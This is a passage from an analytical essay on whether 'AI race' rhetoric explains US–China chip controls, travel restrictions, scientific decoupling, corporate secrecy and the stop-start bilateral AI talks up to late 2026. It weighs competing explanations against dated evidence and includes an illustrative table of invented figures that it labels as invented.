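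Approvals are the right measure of American policy, but they greatly overstate how many chips China received. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that an American official told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had arrived. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that limited deliveries had begun under Chinese import licences. *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Bloomberg, 2026) put Nvidia's licensed sales to China at $2.4 billion in the third quarter, after which the company stopped shipping. A Georgetown researcher told Technopolis News that Beijing had been refusing most deliveries because it wanted demand for its own chips (*Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). A study that used deliveries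 to measure how far the US had loosened its controls would therefore also be measuring Chinese policy.

Other factors did change along with American policy. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick connected the H20 reversal to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed. According to Phenomenal World, American technology companies had reached the limits of what they could earn under the controls, and there were signs that the controls had encouraged Chinese innovation. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) explain each country's strategy in the chip war by that country's internal features, including the relationship between government and private industry. On that view, Nvidia's lobbying could help change American policy while the rivalry stayed the same.

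A defender of the rhetorical explanation can reply that the slogan changed meaning. In Biden's White House, winning meant reaching AGI first, which is a reason to deny China chips, whereas for David Sacks it meant getting the world to use American technology. If each definition led to its policy, the words mattered a good deal, but only through what "winning" meant, which a count of "race" or "beat China" would not show.

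The dates make it doubtful that a settled new definition led to the new policy. In September 2025, two months after the H20 reversal, Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, told Axios that the country still needed a "metric for winning". The administration had also banned the H20 in April, when Sacks was already its lead AI official. It looks as if bargaining and lobbying decided the policy and the definition followed, though a spring 2025 memo using the new definition to argue for sales would change that assessment.

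Both definitions still have supporters, and each side cites figures. In a text published by the Hudson Institute, a think tank, David Feith calls computing power China's main chokepoint in the AI race and cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Fudan University's article cites Stanford's AI Index, which found the best American model just 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on a popular ranking in March 2026. The first figure suggests that chip controls work and the second that they have not kept China far behind, and the accuracy of these figures doesn't depend on whether the contest is called a race.

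Rhetoric doesn't explain the next tightening of policy either, in November 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted the use of American chips through data centres in third countries. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, following scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The rule also requires licences for chip sales to five countries where the government saw a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore. It came out on the day Trump left to meet Xi, so a hostile turn in relations was not the cause. But pressure for such a rule predated the scandal, since the House had already passed a bill on remote access.

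The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, although the bureau itself normally writes export controls. Researchers using process tracing to explain the policy change should therefore look for papers from those two bodies. Counting references to China in the bureau's own speeches would probably tell them very little.

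None of this refutes Ducci and Lee's argument that shifts in dominant narratives, and not only China's growing power, turned American policy from economic engagement to a "tech war". That turn began before the chip controls, and neither Biden nor Trump reversed it. The changes in chip policy since 2022 can show that the call to beat China does not determine how many chips Washington lets companies sell there, but not why Washington came to treat those sales as a question of national security.

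## Testing explanations of secrecy

Critics of race rhetoric often list secrecy among its effects. Governments, scientists and companies keep different things secret for different reasons, so each kind of secrecy has its own competing explanations.

| Kind of secrecy | Examples | Explanations other than race rhetoric |
|---|---|---|
| State secrecy | Classified research, limits on travel | Espionage, loss of skilled staff, dangerous new capabilities |
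| Reduced scientific exchange | Fewer joint papers, fewer foreign students | Investigations, visa rules, the pandemic, better universities in China |
| Corporate secrecy | Undisclosed training data and methods | Commercial competition, fear of misuse, copyright lawsuits |

### Travel limits

Outsiders can hardly measure classified research. The US patent office can order inventors to keep an application secret. The yearly totals of these orders are public, but the topics of the applications are not. Travel limits are easier to date because the people they affect sometimes talk to reporters.

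In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers would reveal confidential information, or that Washington would have one detained as a bargaining chip, as Canada had detained Huawei's finance chief in 2018 at American request. The advice later became a requirement. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg story, reports that travel limits on staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek began at the start of 2026. On 15 September new rules took effect that allow exit bans on people who endanger "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). By the end of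 that month the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission for even short trips abroad.

The timing of the first advice is weak evidence of whether rhetoric or rivalry prompted it. Vance warned about hostile adversaries in February 2025, so American rhetoric could have alarmed Beijing. But DeepSeek had released R1 in January, which gave Beijing a reason to guard its researchers whatever Vance said.

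The tightening in 2026 is harder to blame on rhetoric. InternetUA reports that Chinese officials became more worried about losing technology and talent after Meta bought the start-up Manus for $2 billion, a deal Beijing eventually forced Meta to undo. Rivalry probably mattered, since a buyer from Singapore might have caused less alarm, but the trigger was a purchase. Relations were also calmer in 2026, with a trade truce and three meetings between Trump and Xi. If general hostility had driven the limits, they should not have tightened that year. The calmer relations are weaker evidence about race rhetoric, because American officials kept talking about maintaining their lead.

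Beijing also did not need a new kind of emergency power to restrict travel by engineers at private AI companies. China already restricted travel by nuclear scientists, key university researchers and executives of state companies (吳, 2026, *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*). Officials only had to decide that these engineers belonged in the same category. Security language may have helped them reach that decision, but the documents that would show this are inside Chinese ministries.

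### Comparing changes in two groups

Scientific exchange leaves a much better public record, including papers, citations and CVs, so researchers can study it with difference-in-differences. Suppose some American biologists have research partners in China and others have partners in Europe, and in 2018 the US government begins investigating ties to China. The numbers below are invented.

| Average papers per year | Before 2018 | After 2018 | Change |
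|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with partners in China | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| Biologists with partners in Europe | 8 | 8.5 | +0.5 |

After 2018 the biologists with Chinese partners still publish more than the second group, so comparing the two groups in that period alone would suggest that the investigations did no harm. Comparing the biologists with Chinese partners to their own past would suggest a loss of one paper a year. Difference-in-differences subtracts the second group's change from theirs, which gives −1 − 0.5 = −1.5. This assumes that without the investigations they would also have gained half a paper, reaching 10.5 instead of the 9 they published.

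This assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, though they may start at different levels, as they do here. If the first group would have stayed at 10 anyway, perhaps because its Chinese partners were finding better colleagues at home, the investigations reduced the total by only one paper. Researchers can check whether the two groups moved together before 2018, but not whether they would have continued to do so without the investigations. A pandemic that closed Chinese laboratories for longer than European ones, for example, would break the assumption even if the earlier trends matched perfectly.

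The difference of 1.5 papers also doesn't isolate the effect of rhetoric, because it includes the effect of everything that affected one group and not the other at that time. The investigations might have reduced output by one paper and hostile speeches by half a paper, or the reverse, and the four averages in the table would be the same. To isolate the effect of the speeches, a researcher would need to study scientists who heard them but had no reason to fear an investigation.

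### What the studies of US–China science measured

In August 2018 Francis Collins, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, wrote to universities asking them to look into undisclosed foreign funding. In November the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that ran until early 2022. Three studies estimate how science changed in these years.

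*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) studied life scientists in the United States. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) studied researchers in China who had relied on American co-authors. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) compared students and scientists who had Chinese names, wherever they came from, with everyone else.

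| Study | Exposed group | Comparison group | What changed | Main estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 35,140 US life scientists who had published with colleagues in China | 78,086 who had published with colleagues in other foreign countries | NIH investigations from August 2018 | 2.1% fewer papers in the PubMed database, 10.1% fewer citations to them |
| Aghion and colleagues | 23,662 researchers in China who relied on US co-authors | 17,858 who relied on European co-authors | All US restrictions of 2018 on joint research | 6% fewer citations, about 9% fewer papers in top journals |
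| Flynn and colleagues, students | Ethnically Chinese doctoral students | Other doctoral students | US–China tensions from 2016 | 15% less likely to enter a US programme |
| Flynn and colleagues, scientists | 45,177 ethnically Chinese researchers in the US | 228,139 other researchers in the US | US–China tensions from 2016 | Output down 8–11%, rate of stopping publication up 10% |

None of these figures measures the effect of rhetoric. Jia and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect of a single policy, and the decline they found was already present in 2019, before the pandemic. It was also larger in fields that depended more on NIH money and on Chinese partners, as one would expect if the investigations caused it. But the China Initiative began within three months of the NIH letter, and their method can't separate the effects of the two. The large fall in citations could mean that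 the scientists did less important work or that colleagues became reluctant to cite them.

They also interviewed 12 scientists, who described the damage the investigations did. Two had lost their NIH funding for years. Others had lost access to students and equipment in China, or avoided new projects because a mistake in the paperwork might bring scrutiny. Those who avoided projects were afraid of investigators, and that fear might have been just as strong if no politician had ever called China a threat.

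Aghion and colleagues use "China Initiative" as shorthand for everything the Trump administration did to restrict joint research in 2018, including the NIH investigations. They found that Chinese researchers replaced their lost American co-authors with less accomplished co-authors. From this they calculate that, without the restrictions, China would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021 instead of 60,000. That figure is a rough extrapolation from the researchers most exposed to the United States. They put the loss across all Chinese papers at only 4%.

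The best evidence for an effect of rhetoric comes from Flynn and colleagues. They measured changes from 2016, when Trump was campaigning against China, and found that Chinese enrolment in American doctoral programmes began to fall that year, two years before the main policies. The fall was steeper in Republican-leaning states. Chinese applications also dropped relative to others at one university in a Republican-leaning state, but not at one in a Democratic-leaning state. Visa officers can't have caused a drop in applications. Output also fell among researchers with no professional ties to China, and among those with Chinese surnames but non-Chinese first names, who were probably born to immigrant families. Flynn and colleagues conclude that perceived hostility frightened people away, although they concede that they can't pinpoint a single mechanism.

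The timing of the decline is weaker evidence for the effect of Trump's campaign rhetoric than it seems. American doctoral programmes mostly take applications in the winter and expect an answer by April, so students who started in autumn 2016 had chosen a university before Trump won the Republican nomination. Papers take longer still, which is why Jia and colleagues count 2019 as the first year that a letter of August 2018 could have affected. If output had already started to fall in 2016, the cause may be older than the campaign. Earlier prosecutions are one possible cause. In May 2015, for example, the FBI arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, on charges of sharing technology with China, which prosecutors dropped four months later. Rhetoric could still explain why enrolment kept falling through 2019, but by 2018 visa restrictions and the China Initiative could also have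 contributed.

Researchers can easily lose these distinctions when they cite the results. Aghion and colleagues themselves attribute the fall in enrolment that Flynn's team found to the China Initiative, which began two years after enrolment started falling.

### Whether the investigations needed the rhetoric

Rhetoric could also have made the investigations possible in the first place. Attorney General Jeff Sessions presented Chinese espionage as a threat when he launched the China Initiative, saying that it was increasing rapidly and that "enough is enough". Four years later, *The China Initiative must end* (Thorp, 2022), an editorial by the chief editor of the *Science* journals, argued that the initiative had found little or no evidence of trade secrets going to China. The initiative produced 77 cases, by the count that Flynn and colleagues use. Many involved researchers who had not disclosed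 Chinese affiliations or income, and only a small share included charges of economic espionage.

Still, Sessions probably didn't need to persuade anybody. An attorney general can tell prosecutors what to prioritise without a vote in Congress. Failing to disclose foreign income on a federal grant application was already an offence, and the NIH had sent its letter before Sessions spoke. The NIH needed cooperation only from universities, which it asked to examine their own staff. They may have accepted that Chinese influence was a danger, but they also depended on NIH money, which was reason enough to comply.

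Rhetoric more plausibly influenced whom the investigators chose. By July 2021 the disclosed NIH cases involved 214 scientists, and 90% concerned resources or activities in China, although the policy covered all foreign countries. That suggests targeting, but it may also be that most undisclosed money came from China, which had programmes for recruiting scientists abroad. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing how often the NIH pursued scientists who had hidden money from China with how often it pursued those who had hidden similar sums from, say, Germany. If it pursued cases involving China more often, either the rivalry or the rhetoric could be responsible, and drafts and internal emails might show which.

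The Justice Department closed the China Initiative in February 2022, partly because of the perception that it treated people of Chinese origin unfairly. The rivalry had not eased, and eight months later the same administration imposed its broad chip controls. So neither the rivalry nor the language that went with it was enough to keep the programme going.

### Whether the results carry over to AI

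*US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, by the Australian think tank ASPI, reports that joint American and Chinese research in critical technologies peaked in 2019 and has fallen since. ASPI attributes the decline to policies such as the China Initiative, but its evidence is a correlation in time, and the pandemic, which began the following year, may also have contributed. The finding does suggest that the decline went beyond medicine.

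The size of the effect in AI is much less certain. The NIH could frighten biologists because it paid for their laboratories, but much leading AI research happens in companies that don't need federal grants. AI researchers also post papers and code online, so a Chinese team that loses an American co-author can still read the work. Measures that rely on journals will miss some important AI research, because the field publishes largely at conferences. All this suggests smaller effects, but Aghion and colleagues found larger losses in fields that Americans dominated. American AI also relies heavily on immigrants. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022 about 38% of the top AI researchers working in the United States had earned their first degree in China, so the results on students may matter more for AI than those on joint papers.

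Cooperation increased in one small branch of AI research. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a runner-up in an annual essay contest by the recent graduate Yaqi Li, argues that joint research on AI governance intensified while official cooperation broke down. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held 12 rounds of dialogue since 2019 and published a shared glossary of AI terms, and 88 people from 11 countries signed a 2025 statement of research priorities in Singapore. These are meetings and documents, and they involve far fewer people than the tens of thousands in the studies of science. But private foundations paid for much of the work. If race rhetoric were enough to stop scientists from cooperating, it should have stopped this work too, whereas a threat to government funding would not have.

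### Why companies withhold details

In March 2023 OpenAI published a technical report on its GPT-4 model that left out the model's size, training data and training method, and the computing power used to train it. OpenAI's two stated reasons, the "competitive landscape" and the "safety implications" of large models, did not mention China. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time.

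Companies have since become more secretive. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that scores AI developers on what they disclose, reported that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The project changed its questions and added companies between those years, which may explain part of the drop. It found that companies were least open about training data, computing power and how people use the models.

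Commercial competition explains this pattern best. A company worried about competitors should hide whatever would help them build the same product, and hide it from American firms as carefully as from Chinese ones, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. A company that is behind, or that earns its money from other products, has less to protect. Meta makes most of its money from advertising, and it released the weights of its Llama models for years while it trailed OpenAI.

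Fear of misuse explains some decisions about access. In April 2026 Anthropic let only selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. Fear of misuse is a poor explanation for hiding where training data came from, since a criminal gains little from knowing. Fear of lawsuits is a better explanation, because newspapers and authors have sued several AI companies over copyright, and a published list of sources would help their cases.

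The case that rivalry with China explains the secrecy has become stronger since 2023. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had restricted which employees could see its most sensitive work, a change it sped up after accusing DeepSeek of copying its models. *The New Indian Express* notes that by September 2026 American and Chinese companies and officials were trading such accusations. But DeepSeek sells a competing product at a lower price, so OpenAI would have had a reason to guard against it even if it were not Chinese. A fairer test would be how OpenAI responds when it suspects an American start-up of copying its models. In any case, the secrecy came before the loudest rhetoric, because OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4 two years before it told the White House that Chinese authoritarian AI might prevail.

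Governments can also be responsible for what looks like a company's choice. The News International's *Beijing wants to curb overseas access to China's leading AI models* (2026) reports that the United States has limited access to its top models on national security grounds. Researchers should count such a restriction as state secrecy, even when a company enforces it.

### The open Chinese models

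DeepSeek released the weights of R1 in January 2025 with a paper on how it trained the model, and other Chinese companies have kept releasing theirs. If a race made its competitors secretive, we would expect China's leading models to be secret too. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers have predicted a crackdown since R1's release. In a July 2026 speech, Xi called for encouraging open source, but also for security and controllability.

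The travel limits make it hard to defend the simple account by saying that China isn't racing and so has no reason to hide anything. Chinese companies may publish because they are competing. A company with fewer chips and little name recognition abroad can win users by giving its model away and letting them run it on their own machines. Meta, a US company, did much the same, which suggests that a company's position in the market matters more than its nationality.

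Americans have even used rhetoric about the AI race to argue for openness. The Action Plan encourages open-weight models on the grounds that they could become global standards and so have strategic value. OpenAI released two such models the following month, and Altman praised the idea of the world building on open American AI. The same call to beat China can therefore justify publishing a model or keeping it closed, much as both sides used it in the argument over chip sales.

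The two countries also differ less than they appear to. Weights let people run and modify a model, but they don't reveal the training data, and DeepSeek and Alibaba scored low on the transparency index despite their open releases.

Chinese openness may not last. In July 2026 The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and that concern about American models like Mythos had added to the pressure. If so, a capability shock would be part of the cause of any new limits. In October Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The draft covers transfers of the underlying technology but not access through websites and apps. Days later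 a social media account affiliated with state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, so for now the state is supervising open releases, not forbidding them. If Chinese companies stop publishing weights once their models match the best American ones, and official language about the race has not changed, that will suggest they were open mainly because they were behind.

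## Comparing failed and resumed AI talks

In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first talks on the dangers of AI. They agreed on nothing and did not hold another round for more than two years. Critics of race rhetoric list this gap among its harms, but the talks resumed in 2026 under a president who talks about winning the AI race more often than his predecessor did.

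### How to compare episodes

Comparing periods in the relationship between two countries avoids some problems of comparing different countries. The United States and China kept the same political systems and the same dispute over Taiwan between 2024 and 2026, so a researcher can rule these out as reasons the two governments talked in one year and not in another, and concentrate on what changed.

The main weakness is the small number of cases. Five factors that are each either present or absent can combine in 32 ways, but there are only seven main episodes to compare. The episodes also affect each other, since diplomats who got nothing in Geneva will remember that in later talks. And a list of famous meetings leaves out the months when officials could have talked about AI but didn't.

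Researchers can reduce bias by writing down what each explanation predicts before looking at the outcomes, and by having the rhetoric scored by someone who doesn't know which talks succeeded. Otherwise, they may find harsher language before every failure because they expect to.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Race rhetoric blocks talks | Talks fail when rhetoric is loud | Talks begin while rhetoric is loud |
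| Rivalry decides | Governments agree only to what costs them little | A costly concession |
| Mismatched delegations | Talks succeed once both sides send suitable people | Success with similar delegations |
| Grievances over chips | Talks go better when both sides leave chips out | Progress while chips dominate the agenda |
| US elections | Talks stall around a change of president | Long gaps at other times |
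| Capability shock | Talks follow an alarming advance and deal with its dangers | Talks begin without one |
| Wider thaw | AI talks follow progress on trade | A thaw without AI talks |
| Softer language | Rhetoric about AI cools before talks begin | Rhetoric stays the same |

The two governments often describe the same meeting differently, so a strict record would list as agreed only what appears in both accounts.

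| Episode | Rivalry | Rhetoric | Recent advances in AI | Who took part | What was agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Calmer since late 2023, but new US tariffs the same day | White House speaks publicly more of risk than of a race | GPT-4, a year earlier | US technology officials; Chinese diplomats | Nothing |
| Lima, November 2024 | More chip controls two weeks later | Commission proposes a "Manhattan Project" for AGI three days later | Models that reason at length | Biden and Xi | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
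| Paris, February 2025 | New US tariffs on Chinese goods | Vance warns of hostile adversaries | DeepSeek R1 | Vance and a Chinese vice-premier, with many other governments | About 60 countries, including China, sign a statement; the US does not |
| Rival plans, July 2025 | Tariff truce; H20 sales resume | The Action Plan's opening line | Nothing like R1 | No joint meeting on AI | Nothing |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trade truce | Bessent says the US must set the global standard | Mythos, a month earlier | Trump and Xi | To hold talks on AI |
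| New York and Washington, September 2026 | Truce extended | Trump resists new guardrails | Mythos; Chinese models close behind | Trade negotiators, then Trump and Xi | A dialogue and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Friendly summit, but a new chip rule three days earlier | Bessent says US laboratories must keep their lead | Chinese models close behind | Trump and Xi | AI should stay under human control |

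### Why nothing followed Geneva

This record counts against the simple claim that race rhetoric blocks talks. The White House's public language was milder at the time of the Geneva talks than in any later episode under Trump, yet those talks produced nothing. In spring 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in a post that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Transformer, which quoted the post, also noted a report that Bessent would lead talks that the US and China were considering.

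Rhetoric might still have delayed the talks. The eight months of delay under Biden and the sixteen under Trump before the Beijing summit need different explanations.

The White House sent Tarun Chhabra, one of the officials linked to the chip controls, to the Geneva talks, and the State Department sent its envoy for new technologies. Foreign Ministry diplomats led the Chinese side. In ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a set of expert comments from mid-2026, one contributor observes that critics of engagement cite the lack of technical experts leading the Chinese delegation. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology. Biden announced a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars on the day of the talks.

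The make-up of the delegations now looks like a weaker explanation for the failure of the Geneva talks than it did in 2024. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the September 2026 talks took place within the regular trade consultations led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. Neither is a technical expert, but both outrank the officials who met in Geneva, so authority may have mattered more than expertise. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly says that officials in Beijing need a "green light from the top" before they can engage.

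Grievances over chips fit the record better. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent's proposal for such a system, made to Chinese officials in Manhattan in September 2026, left out chip export controls. The two governments agreed to an incident channel within a week. Chip controls are part of the rivalry rather than the rhetoric, so if they spoiled the Geneva talks, milder speeches would not have prevented that.

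Rhetoric could have affected the talks less directly. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026), the Tsinghua scholar Xiao argues that many in China believe American security language hides a plan to contain their country. A government that believed this had good reason to send diplomats to Geneva to complain rather than engineers to compare tests. But the October 2022 controls would have encouraged the same belief without any speeches. Internal Chinese papers on the choice of delegation might show whether the rhetoric or the controls mattered, but nobody outside the government has seen them.

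The American election probably did more than rhetoric to prevent a second round of talks in 2024. China's account of Jake Sullivan's visit to Beijing that August still mentioned holding one at a suitable time. By then Biden had ended his campaign and Beijing could expect a different president within months, so waiting made sense regardless of the rhetoric about an AI race.

But an approaching change of president did not prevent every agreement. Eleven days after Trump's victory, Biden and Xi met in Lima and, according to both governments, affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was already American policy, so the statement required no change from Washington, and there is no sign that it forced Beijing to cancel anything. One would expect this kind of agreement if rivalry limits what the two governments will accept. The agreement is also evidence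 against the strong claim about rhetoric, because a congressional commission was about to publish its call for a "Manhattan Project".

### The first sixteen months under Trump

The case that rhetoric hindered talks is stronger for Trump's first sixteen months. According to the same ChinaFile contributor, his administration at first seemed opposed to restrictions on leading AI laboratories, citing competition with China as a reason. Officials who think any restriction helps China have little to discuss with Chinese officials about safety.

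The Paris summit of February 2025 is weaker evidence than it looks. The United States refused to sign a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that China did sign. But Britain, which did not share the American rhetoric, also refused, saying the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Vance spent much of his speech attacking European regulation, so the Trump administration would probably have disliked the statement even if China had not attended. Refusing to sign a text drafted by France is also a different decision from refusing to talk to China.

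Washington published the Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Three days later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation, and China published its own plan for global governance. On 28 July the two governments began a round of trade talks in Stockholm. Calling AI a race for dominance did not stop them from meeting. It may have kept AI safety off the agenda, but relations had only begun to recover from that spring's tariffs of more than 100%, so the two sides already had urgent business to discuss.

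### What the participant in Shanghai said

The most direct evidence of harm comes from the same week. Samm Sacks of New America was in Shanghai for the conference when the Action Plan came out. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one gathering pointed to the plan's first line, about a race for "global dominance", and said it made things very hard for people in China who were trying to argue for safety guardrails.

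This account describes a believable mechanism. A Chinese official who proposes slowing down for safety has to answer colleagues who say that the Americans won't. If an official American document includes a pledge to win the AI race, those colleagues can quote it. The effect would appear inside Chinese ministries, well before anyone proposed a meeting with Washington, so a study of speeches and summits would miss it.

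But the account is a second-hand report from one unnamed person, who was speaking in front of an American. A Chinese advocate of guardrails might want an American to hear that Washington was to blame. The account may still be true, and some Chinese advocates have probably had this experience, but it is much harder to say how often, or whether they lost any decision as a result.

The participant blamed the plan's opening line, but Chinese opponents of guardrails could have quoted its chapter on export controls instead. Isolating the effect of the wording would require imagining the same plan with a plainer introduction.

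Judging by later events, the advocates don't seem to have suffered a lasting defeat. The ChinaFile contributor who describes Geneva writes that Beijing has since raised AI safety on its policy agenda. *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the White House in September 2026, while Trump resisted curbs. The opening line may still have slowed the advocates for some months. To find out, a researcher could interview several of them separately, ask which proposals stalled after July 2025, and check the dates against drafts.

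### Why the talks resumed

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public because of its hacking abilities. After that, some officials in the White House, which had been hostile to regulation, began to say that some regulation might be wise. A month later, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to hold government talks on AI.

Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the shock had heightened high-level concern in both the United States and China. Another ChinaFile contributor writes that Chinese officials asked for access to the model and did not get it, and that Chinese security companies admitted they had nothing comparable.

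The stated purpose of the talks also fits the view that a shared danger helped bring them about. Bessent said in Beijing that the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking" and that they would look for ways to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". Both governments have reason to worry about a model that could help criminals attack banks in either country. If friendlier relations alone had led to the talks, the two sides would have had less reason to focus on this danger.

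Relations more broadly had started to improve earlier. Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce in South Korea in October 2025, and China's account of that meeting listed AI among the areas with good prospects for cooperation. Six months then passed without AI talks. This could mean that better relations were not enough and that Mythos made the difference. The delay could also reflect the summit schedule, since the two leaders did not meet again until May and governments like to save announcements for summits. Trump had accepted an invitation to Beijing before the end of 2025, so the two might have announced talks there even if Anthropic had never built Mythos.

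The thaw certainly affected the form of the talks, because the first session took place within the trade consultations. AI was one item in a larger bargain. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists better communication on AI risks alongside a framework for $30 billion of tariff cuts and an extension of the truce to January 2027. The hardest disputes, over Taiwan and technology competition, remained unresolved after the September meeting (ChinaFile, *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit*, 2026).

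Adding the quiet periods, and the agreement of November 2023 that led to Geneva, gives a better test of the two explanations.

| Period | Thaw in relations | Recent AI advance that alarmed governments | New talks on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | No; the US shoots down a Chinese balloon | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | No |
| November 2023 to May 2024 | Yes; Biden and Xi meet in California | GPT-4 | Yes |
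| Early 2025 | No; tariffs rise | DeepSeek R1 | No |
| November 2025 to March 2026 | Yes; trade truce | None like GPT-4 or Mythos | No |
| May to September 2026 | Yes | Mythos | Yes |

Talks began only in the two periods when US–China relations improved and an AI advance caused alarm. This suggests that an alarming advance gives governments a reason to talk about AI, and that better relations let them act on it.

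The comparison has only five rows, and the scoring is debatable. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used one of its models to run an espionage campaign with little human help. If that counts as a shock, there was a period with both conditions and no talks. It could be excluded because it set the two countries against each other instead of threatening both. The same is true of R1, which alarmed Washington because a Chinese company had nearly caught up. But this distinction is easier to draw when we already know which shocks led to talks.

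Another possible cause is the narrowing gap between the two countries' models, since a country may be more willing to talk as its lead shrinks. China Daily cites Bloomberg Intelligence, which put the best Chinese models 15% behind American ones on test scores early in 2026, 9% behind in May and about 3% behind by October. But Washington agreed to talk in May, before most of the drop from 9% to 3%, and Mythos was not among the leading American models available to the public.

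Softer language about AI is the weakest explanation for the resumed talks. Bessent posted about setting the global standard at about the time officials were considering the talks. In September, after the first session had taken place, Trump announced on the day he hosted Xi that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). The headline of Roytburg (2026), *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, accurately describes the contrast between these public statements and the talks.

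Language about China in general did soften. After the Beijing summit, the two governments spoke of "constructive strategic stability", and in Shenzhen Trump called Xi a friend. This supports the view that blames talk of China as an enemy, but not the view that blames talk of an AI race. The softer language is also hard to separate from the thaw in relations, because friendlier language is part of a thaw.

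Security rhetoric can be used to argue for talks with a rival as well as against them. Chow reported that Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, told an audience in July 2026 that dialogue was "self-preservation from a national security standpoint". Chu argued that the United States needs to see where China is going and understand its vulnerabilities, and she mentioned exploiting them.

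The two governments' agreement to talk in May 2026 is a problem for the account Xiao wrote that March. Xiao argued that the American habit of treating AI as a security matter had destroyed trust, and that Chinese diplomacy usually requires trust before cooperation. The governments agreed to talk with little sign that trust had returned. However, Xiao had left room for this by recommending limited steps that require little trust.

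### Two decisions in May 2026

In the same month as the Beijing summit, the White House was preparing an executive order on the safety of advanced models. The order was reportedly delayed on the grounds that it would make the United States lose its lead over China. The US government therefore put off a safety measure at home while agreeing to discuss safety with China, though it faced the same rival and used much the same language in both cases.

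This comparison controls for more than any other in the record, because the rivalry, the president and the recent shock were the same for both decisions. The kind of decision differed. An order applies only to American companies, so its opponents could say that China would keep going while America waited. Talks commit both sides or neither, and they don't slow anyone down. The race argument may therefore work against limits that a country imposes on itself alone, and much less well against talks.

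The delay lasted only a few weeks. By June, according to ChinaFile, Trump had issued an order that set up a voluntary 30-day period of government oversight before companies release their models. The race argument did not stop the order, but it may have weakened it if earlier drafts required companies to take part. If participation was voluntary from the start, the argument did little more than delay the order. Dated drafts would show which happened.

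They might also show who was using the argument. AI companies have their own reasons to dislike a 30-day wait before a release, and warning about China is more persuasive than complaining about the cost. If the companies had asked for the same changes without mentioning China and got them, the rhetoric would have made no difference. Trump still preferred voluntary measures afterwards. The Star reported in October that he had announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large technology companies.

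### Whether the new dialogue has met

The two countries have held the dialogue at least once, in September 2026, during the trade consultations. China's Commerce Ministry announced the session a few days later and said almost nothing about its content. The leaders then gave the dialogue a formal name and a date for the next exchange, which was "by November 2026" in the White House text and "in November" in the Chinese text, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

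Bessent raised expectations before the Shenzhen summit in a speech on 10 November. He said the meeting there would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Chan had hoped the November round would make the talks a regular process and give the two sides a way to communicate about fast-moving cross-border incidents.

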